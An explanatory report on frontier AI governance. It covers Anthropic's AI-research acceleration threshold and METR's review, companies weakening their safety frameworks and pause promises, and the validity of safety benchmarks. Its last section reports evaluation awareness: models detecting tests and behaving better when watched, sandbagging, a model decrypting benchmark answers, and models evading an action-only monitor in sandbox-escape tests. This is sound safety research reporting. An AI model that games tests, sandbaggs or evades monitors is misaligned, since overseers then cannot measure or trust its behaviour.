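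Small samples leave a lot of room for error. If a company asks ten randomly chosen researchers whether a model could do a colleague's job and all ten say no, up to about 26% of its researchers could still think the answer is yes, by the calculation for trials without a failure.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. A single answer matters more in a small survey, and a negative answer presumably supported the company's conclusion. Like the error in JPMorgan's spreadsheet, this mistake made the risk look smaller.

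The argument had a bigger gap, which even a perfect survey would not have fixed. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research. METR objected that AI might substantially speed up research long before then, which could also be dangerous.

If METR had relied only on the report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released the model, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic was right about the risk, as far as anyone can tell, but its published argument for releasing the model was weaker than the company thought. METR recommended a larger survey with better questions and more use of leading indicators.

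### Just under two

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026, covering its models as of July 15. It rated the risk from automated research as low. But according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was less confident in that rating than before because models had saturated its best tests of research tasks, meaning they scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's staff had a similar problem with publicly available models.

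Anthropic's tests were saturated, so it needed other evidence, such as how quickly its models were improving. Its public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

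METR read the private version of Anthropic's risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures. METR considered the public version an understatement, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

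"Less than a factor of 2" accurately describes 1.97, but it would also describe 1.2, and a reader would draw very different conclusions from the two numbers.

METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the assessment drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and on interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was a large part of the reason.

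### How the baseline decides the answer

Suppose a company scores its models on a scale that combines many tests, and its best score has risen by 27 points in the past year. Whether its progress has doubled depends on the old pace:

| Old pace (points a year) | New pace ÷ old pace | Has progress doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 14 | 1.9 | No |
| 15 | 1.8 | No |

Everyone in this example agrees about the past year. Their estimates of the earlier pace differ by at most 1.5 points, which could easily happen if they started counting from different models.

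Anthropic's case is much more uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The threshold of 2 is well inside that range. A commenter on the forum LessWrong had Claude redraw METR's graph with different choices of models (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). One plausible fit was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. METR's estimate deserves more weight because its researchers saw evidence that was missing from the graph, but the exercise shows how much the answer depends on the choice of trend line.

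The July wording could also raise the baseline. Anthropic's progress had already sped up in 2025, and the company was fairly confident that AI was not the cause. If that faster pace lasted for three generations of models, it could count as the fastest sustained pace without AI. The higher baseline would put Anthropic further from the threshold, and METR's comparison with the whole period from March 2024 would then overstate the case that progress had doubled.

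With this much uncertainty, the burden of proof matters. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. METR's finding that a crossing was plausible would probably have triggered the safeguards. Under the current policy, the threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so the company can be quite unsure whether it has crossed the threshold and still have no obligation to act.

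### Met by expectation

Anthropic gave its final decision in the documents it filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of these documents. In the first, on October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it admitted that this had happened before and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

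On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It also removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The card describes the model's abilities and safety tests, and in it Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The model was not close to replacing all of the company's research staff.

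The two statements are compatible because, under the policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it either observes or expects doubled progress. The system card is about one model, while the filing is about how quickly a series of models is improving.

It makes sense to allow expectations because benchmark scores lag behind research. The research behind a model is finished by the time anyone can test it. If Anthropic waited for several models to confirm a faster trend, it might begin preparing a year late. The 2025 wording also allowed projections, although they do not appear in the February 2026 wording.

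But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. The filing did not say which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic's forecasts for those models were among the material METR could not publish. Outsiders could still argue about the public data, and some used it to reach the same conclusion without a forecast. On November 6, Cotra argued that the pace METR had measured already crossed the threshold.

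### Did the criterion improve or move?

The kinder reading is that Anthropic kept improving a poor definition. The 2025 wording relied on an informal estimate, the February 2026 wording had two meanings, and the April wording could have applied to a company whose progress was flat. Anthropic published each new text, and it admitted in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

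The November decision is the best evidence for this reading. Anthropic could have cited the Mythos 5.2 system card to say that it had not crossed the threshold. Instead, it used the broadest part of its own definition to conclude that it had. But a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to describe its risks fully, so securities lawyers may have partly shaped the decision.

A less kind reading is that Anthropic changed the criterion as it got closer to meeting it. The company dropped the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after reporting that the threshold was hard to rule out. In July, a week before the cutoff date for the August report, it made the acceleration threshold harder to meet in two ways. Its private estimate for the cutoff date was then just under the limit.

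This timing is suspicious, but less so than it looks, because people tend to find the flaws in a definition when they first have to apply it to a close case. Even an honest company will therefore make many of its revisions near the threshold. One way to tell an honest revision from a self-serving one is to run the old and new versions on the same data, as US bank regulators recommended for risk models. If Anthropic's figures for July 15 lead to the same result under the April and July wordings, the revision made no difference in August. Most outsiders can't run this test because they lack the figures.

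The record looks more like honest revision than an attempt to escape the threshold, but if Anthropic had been trying to escape it, no outsider could have stopped the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. The review therefore leaves the criterion itself unexamined, a problem Argyris would have recognized.

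### What crossing the threshold required

At the upper level of the 2025 policy, Anthropic would need security at least strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models, and a written case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned AI to an acceptable level.

In the current policy, similar measures appear mainly as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It doesn't have to delay development, except in certain situations that depend on its competitors. Its own plans for the threshold are to:

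- carry out ambitious research projects on security;
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behavior by employees or AI systems;
- assess its models systematically for harmful tendencies, partly by studying their internal workings;
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its established bug bounty programs, which pay people for finding them; and
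- publish risk reports on this work, with at least one outside reviewer.

Anthropic had begun some of this long before November, launching the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached its goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties for its biological weapons filters. The early start counts in the company's favor, but it also means that crossing the threshold changed less than it might seem. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications."

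The way Anthropic met the threshold also leaves a gap in the rules on outside review. The policy requires a full external review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic has said that the threshold has been met, but not by its newest released model. In its list of plans, the company promises an outside reviewer anyway, but it could argue that the full review is not required because it does not yet have a highly capable model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could close this gap by requesting a review itself, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had that power for the August report and did not use it.

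## AI companies rewriting their own safety frameworks

The threshold for AI research is a small part of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, and the company has rewritten most of the rest as well. A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models and acting on the results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies.

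A company can have good reason to revise its safety framework, since anyone who writes safety rules for technology that doesn't exist yet will get some of them wrong. But the same company decides whether to loosen a rule and benefits if it does.

### What a framework contains

To write a safety framework, a company first lists the ways its models could cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. It then decides how much risk to accept and sets thresholds that should give warning before a model exceeds that level. For each threshold, it names safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or security against theft of the model. The framework should also make clear who makes these decisions and who checks them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly this outline, which draws on risk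 management in aviation, nuclear power and banking.

The central rule requires a company to have certain safeguards in place if a model crosses a capability threshold. For example, if a model could significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the company must have strong filters in place. In a complete framework, the company also promises to stop developing or releasing the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Without that promise, the company can continue developing and releasing a model that has crossed the threshold.

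### Who writes and interprets the rules

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the rules, decide whether a risk report is adequate, and decide whether development can continue. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application," so one employee helps write the rules, interprets them and approves decisions under them. A risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

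Anthropic's staff are a further check. They can report violations anonymously and to someone other than the officer. The policy also relies on employees who see the full risk reports to object if the public version leaves out something important. All staff with regular clearance used to get the full reports, but in July 2026 Anthropic limited them to a group of at least 200 people because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. The rest now get a version with minimal redactions.

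OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews safeguards and makes recommendations. Management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's coverage of the 2025 framework. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove management's power to override the group. OpenAI's first framework made the company's Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the document. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

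The institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without top executives' agreement. It advised Meta to set up a way to audit its framework. In late 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic was the only one of 12 companies to describe in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer.

### From a promise to a condition

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
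|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on stopping | Before February 2026: "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Current policy, on its strictest recommendations: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Anthropic on rivals | 2023: may loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency" | October 2024: may do so if a rival "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
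| OpenAI on release | Before April 2025: no model above "medium risk" | April 2025: safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

Anthropic's old promise, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, was weaker than it sounded. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", so it could use temporary measures instead of stopping.

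Anthropic also widened its exception for rivals, as Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the exception covered cases such as a reckless bad actor likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. A year later, the exception also covered an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards, although Anthropic said it would press the US government to regulate in that case.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety framework to reduce the safeguards it promises regardless of what its rivals do. Previously, it would adopt strong safeguards by default but could lower them if a rival did without them. Now it will add stronger safeguards if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower any safeguards already in place.

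Anthropic's current policy reverses the burden of proof, because uncertainty about rivals, once a reason to keep a safeguard, can now be a reason not to wait for one. The policy requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, and its own safeguards are worse. A single secretive competitor could make both kinds of evidence impossible to get. If several companies are close in capability and some are careless, which may be the most dangerous situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

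OpenAI had already moved in this direction with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, which replaced a ceiling on risk with two levels of capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open up new routes. High models need adequate safeguards before release, Critical models also need them during development, and someone has to judge what is adequate. OpenAI also added what AiNews called a "competitive response clause", which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model.

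If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could loosen the rules at all of them. Each company could then cite the others' weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own again, much as each shuttle flight with damage became a precedent for the next waiver. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals all depend on companies in several countries stopping together under verifiable terms. Nobody had defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

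### Why the companies changed their rules

Anthropic describes some of its early thresholds as provisional. It wrote that its first threshold for self-copying AI came from "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the danger. In 2024 it decided that the abilities described in that threshold did not justify the safeguards they would have triggered.

Later thresholds proved hard to apply. In its explanation of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic called them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company applied the stronger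 safeguards as a precaution, but it had little evidence to persuade other companies or governments to act.

Fixed rules can also have bad effects. Anthropic originally had to test its models every three months, and found that this schedule led its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. A threshold that triggers expensive safeguards or a pause also gives a company a reason not to admit that a model has crossed it. Williams and Freund report that this incentive was one of the justifications for the rewrite. It is a good reason to let somebody else decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but Anthropic kept that decision and removed the penalty for crossing one.

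The companies' most important argument is that the world might not be safer if only one of them paused. Anthropic wrote that if the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It also quoted a report by the research organization RAND, which said that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

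Suppose there are three companies. A careful one has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and the other two have a 3% chance each, for a total of about 7%. If the careful company pauses development and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 6%. But its customers and researchers may move to its rivals, which could then advance faster. If each rival's risk rises to 4%, the total is about 8%, higher than without the pause. In this example, the pause reduces the total risk only if each rival's risk stays below about 3.5%.

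The argument therefore depends on how rivals would react, which is very hard to predict. It also works only for a company that really is safer than its rivals, and several companies may believe this about themselves. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real but note that a pause would also credibly signal danger and could push others to act, which might reduce the risk from rivals.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" but that companies needed to slow down. He also announced a delay of at least six weeks for Anthropic's next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company delayed the model's training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier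 model to address security*, reports that it delayed the release.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors evidently did not expect a pause as short as six weeks to do the company serious harm. But this was only one morning's trading, less than two weeks after the shares went on sale. Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress on safety and security to go ahead.

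Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. As in its safety policy, the company recommends more for the whole industry than it is willing to do alone.

### Two sets of grades

For the Summer 2026 index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which was safety frameworks:

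| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The reviewers called the retreat from pause promises a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." They wanted Anthropic to reverse its February change, but gave its framework the highest grade. They also said that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

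Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI had published a more detailed assessment in December 2025. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

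The study also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 60% on the first of two criteria and 10% on the second, and another company scores the reverse. Each averages 35%, but a company that copied the better half of each framework would score 60%. The real frameworks combined this way would score 54%, three times the median. This helps answer claims that stronger commitments are impractical, because at least one company had already made each of them. But a commitment that is feasible alone may be harder to keep alongside all the others.

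### Who chose the grading criteria

The Future of Life Institute, which ran the index, has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A panel with different concerns might have chosen other indicators, though this doesn't make the reviewers wrong, and people who worry about a danger often know the most about it. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that publish their models for others to inspect and modify.

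One of the 37 indicators is whether a company took part in the institute's own survey, which five of the nine companies did. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is better evidence of its opinions than of how it tests its models.

Each reviewer could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so the public can't tell whether the reviewers agreed or were deeply split. A score of 2.0, equivalent to a C, could mean that all seven reviewers gave a C, or that three gave an A, one gave a C and three gave an F.

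Small differences can also change a grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one of the seven reviewers had graded it one step higher in every area, its score would have risen by about 0.04, enough to keep its C+. The institute had also added two indicators since the previous edition, on safety incidents and military use, so a lower grade does not by itself show that a company's conduct got worse.

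SaferAI's study is easier to check, because it includes a quotation and an explanation for each of its 780 scores. But its criteria follow a risk management framework that SaferAI's Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, proposed with colleagues earlier in 2025. SaferAI uses other industries' practices as its benchmark and acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Both assessments rank Anthropic first, but they reward many of the same things, so their agreement is only modest evidence that either measures safety.

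Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that companies may not keep them. A company could raise its score by adding promises it doesn't intend to keep and lower it by deleting them, even though deleting them would give readers a more accurate idea of what it will do. The index covers more than documents, but it too relies largely on what companies publish or report about themselves.

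A numerical threshold is not always better than a verbal one. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for AI research included a number, but it was based partly on an informal estimate.

### Justified or convenient?

A company that has found a real flaw in a rule should be able to explain the flaw before the new rule takes effect, while others can still object. It should give reasons specific enough for outsiders to check, and ask for the opinion of someone who doesn't gain from the change. A dishonest company could do all this too, but it would be more likely to get caught.

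AI companies have rarely given advance notice of changes to their safety frameworks. Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and it did so for the revisions of October 2024, May 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI's 2025 framework is also dated the day it was released.

Anthropic has done much better at giving reasons. It keeps old versions of its framework online, usually with the changes marked, and lists its own failures to comply. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Changing a rule just after breaking it looks bad, but the delay was trivial, the company reported it voluntarily, and its explanation that rushing makes the tests worse is plausible.

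The revision of May 14, 2025 is more troubling. Anthropic narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against theft of its models by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees, and put the standard into effect for the first time that same month. It argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to get around a model's filters than to steal the model. An independent security expert could have assessed this argument, but Anthropic called the revision "minor" and announced it on the day it took effect.

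Anthropic published long and specific reasons for the February 2026 rewrite. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, then came to view the change more favorably, partly because the new risk reports and safety goals made the company more open. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy, but noted that many people had believed the promise to pause was binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. Outside opinions like theirs should come before a change, but they published their analysis afterwards. Anthropic must consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust on amendments, but the policy doesn't require the company to publish or follow the trust's view.

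OpenAI explained its 2025 change less fully. It said it had "streamlined" its levels, and Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer categories. But streamlining doesn't explain why a company would need to relax its safeguards when a rival does. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. When a company doesn't list and explain its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is responding to new evidence or lowering its standards.

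Anthropic publishes a safety roadmap, a list of goals for improving its safeguards, and says it will try not to make these goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them." Its policy has no similar rule for changes to thresholds or to promises about pausing.

OpenAI gave more warning of its next rewrite. On August 18, 2026, it announced that it was revising its framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The timing was suspicious, but two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI applied the existing threshold for hacking ability to its new model, Astra, and concluded that Astra had met it. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, which required stronger safeguards. If OpenAI adopts a new definition under which Astra would no longer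 be Critical, outsiders will be able to see that it has raised the threshold.

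## Whether AI safety tests measure safety

A threshold for hacking ability, like the one OpenAI applied to Astra, is useful only if a company can tell which models have crossed it. Companies mostly rely on tests to find out, but a test may measure the wrong thing or be too easy. The model may also recognize the test and behave differently, or the grader may misjudge its answers.

### What benchmarks measure

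Many tests of language models are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well researchers design them. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, which a keyword search, an AI model and then 29 experts narrowed down to 445 that introduced a new benchmark. The experts recorded how each paper defined, tested and scored the property it claimed to measure.

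Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers (78%) defined the property they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Safety tests are especially prone to this problem because researchers disagree about what terms such as "harmlessness" mean. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. If one model answers 90 out of 100 independent questions correctly and another answers 86, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so the first model's lead may be due to chance.

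Some benchmarks reuse whatever questions are easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its writers chose numbers that are easy to calculate by hand, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger ones. Bean and colleagues recommend precisely defining the property to be measured, choosing representative tasks, keeping some questions secret and analyzing the model's errors.

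The review had its own measurement problems. When a second expert checked 46 of the papers, the two experts' agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The review also stopped at 2024 and left out tests that companies released without peer review, which may matter most for decisions about new models.

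A safety benchmark may also measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with capabilities. A company could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety without having done any safety work. Suppose a benchmark tests knowledge of how to respond to chemical spills. A model that knows more chemistry will score higher, but it may also be more useful to someone who wants to poison people.

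A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, they are safer in that respect. But the benchmark's scores can't show whether safeguards are keeping up with capabilities. A weak correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

More recent work borrows from psychology, where researchers have long had to test their own tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two of psychology's checks to 56 benchmarks. The first, convergent validity, is whether tests of the same property give similar results. For instance, two honesty tests should rank models in roughly the same order. The second, discriminant validity, is whether tests of different properties give different results. If an honesty test ranks models just as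 a mathematics test does, it may not be measuring honesty.

### Tests that are too easy

Companies often argue that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous. This argument works only if the model fails the test. Suppose a company has 100 questions that anyone would need to answer to build a certain weapon. If the model gets 20 right, the company has a good argument that the model isn't dangerous. If it gets 98 right, the test is saturated, and the model could be slightly or vastly more capable than the test requires.

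METR rates models by their "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and it had often guessed how long they would take people instead of timing them. If a company had set a threshold at 24 hours, this result could not have shown whether the model had crossed it.

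Opus 4.6 also maxed out the tests Anthropic had used to show that earlier models could not replace an entry-level researcher. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, the company instead surveyed 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not do the job.

By November 2026, models' research abilities were "getting harder to measure", according to Kinniment and colleagues, and METR had added harder tasks. Some would take people far longer and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

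Models still do badly on these tasks, so the results provide some evidence about what models can't do. But METR's staff had to judge the designs, whereas a computer can check whether a program runs. Choosing tasks that avoid saturation can therefore make grading slower and more subjective.

When they run out of tests, forecasters often extrapolate from other scores, which may exaggerate what models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on AI's performance inside the companies. The estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap doesn't prove the test results wrong, because work inside a company is messier than a test, but it is a reason not to use them to measure how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

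### Cars that recognized a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars met the limits on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, when US regulators tested them in a laboratory. The cars ran on rollers through a fixed driving routine. Volkswagen's software detected the routine from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and ran the emission controls fully, but turned them down on the road.

Outsiders measured the difference between laboratory and road emissions before regulators acted. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had met it in a California laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which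 showed that diesel cars could do so.

The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and US regulators did not publicly accuse it of cheating until September 2015. The European Union began requiring road tests for new types of car in 2017, though at first it allowed these cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

### Models that recognize a test

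Language models can also recognize tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured it in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They showed records of the model's work to separate copies of it and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. For every group of standard tests, the copies labeled about 99% or more of the records as tests. They mislabeled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The copies relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

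The team also used AI monitors to check GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it had noticed, without being asked, that it was being tested. The table includes tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, and for reward hacking, in which it cheats to get a high score.

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Scheming tests | Reward hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
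| Labels the record a test when asked | 5.38% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Mentions a safety test in its reasoning | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasons about how overseers will judge it | 0.12% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

A model that can identify a test when asked isn't necessarily thinking about that while it works. But suppose a model recognizes 99% of tests as it works and mistakes 5.4% of real conversations for tests. If it never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise, it would misbehave in about 0.1% of test conversations and 9.5% of real ones. Running more tests would make the 0.1% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the real rate.

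Some evidence suggests that models behave better when their reasoning mentions being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed mentions of being evaluated, and less often when they inserted them.

But a test can also make models look less safe than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them a purpose for the test changed their scores substantially, in opposite directions depending on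 whether the purpose was correct. The models with the largest gaps between test and real behavior most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model might ignore a warning because it thinks the test is about persistence.

Claude Fable 5.2 may be more sensitive to tests than earlier models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. When a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour," Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and tentative, and it tested one line in one environment. The line also hinted at the purpose of the test, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's findings.

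Recognizing a test could also affect measurements of a model's ability. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien warns of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a capability test. A company might then conclude that a dangerous model was below the threshold for stronger safeguards and leave them off. Awareness can also inflate scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking a benchmark and decrypted the answers.

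Companies outside the US have the same problem. Neo Research, a lab in Singapore, found evaluation awareness in several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6, which scored 60% (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Chinese models had been near zero a few months earlier (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*).

### What good behavior in a test is worth

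By early December 2026, OpenAI was saying that its newer models could often detect when they were being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers evaluators expect, which would make its good behavior in tests weaker evidence of how it will treat users.

Evaluators can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but that is becoming less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked to, can better control what their reasoning reveals. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their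 actions. The technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), states that some properties that make models easier to monitor were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

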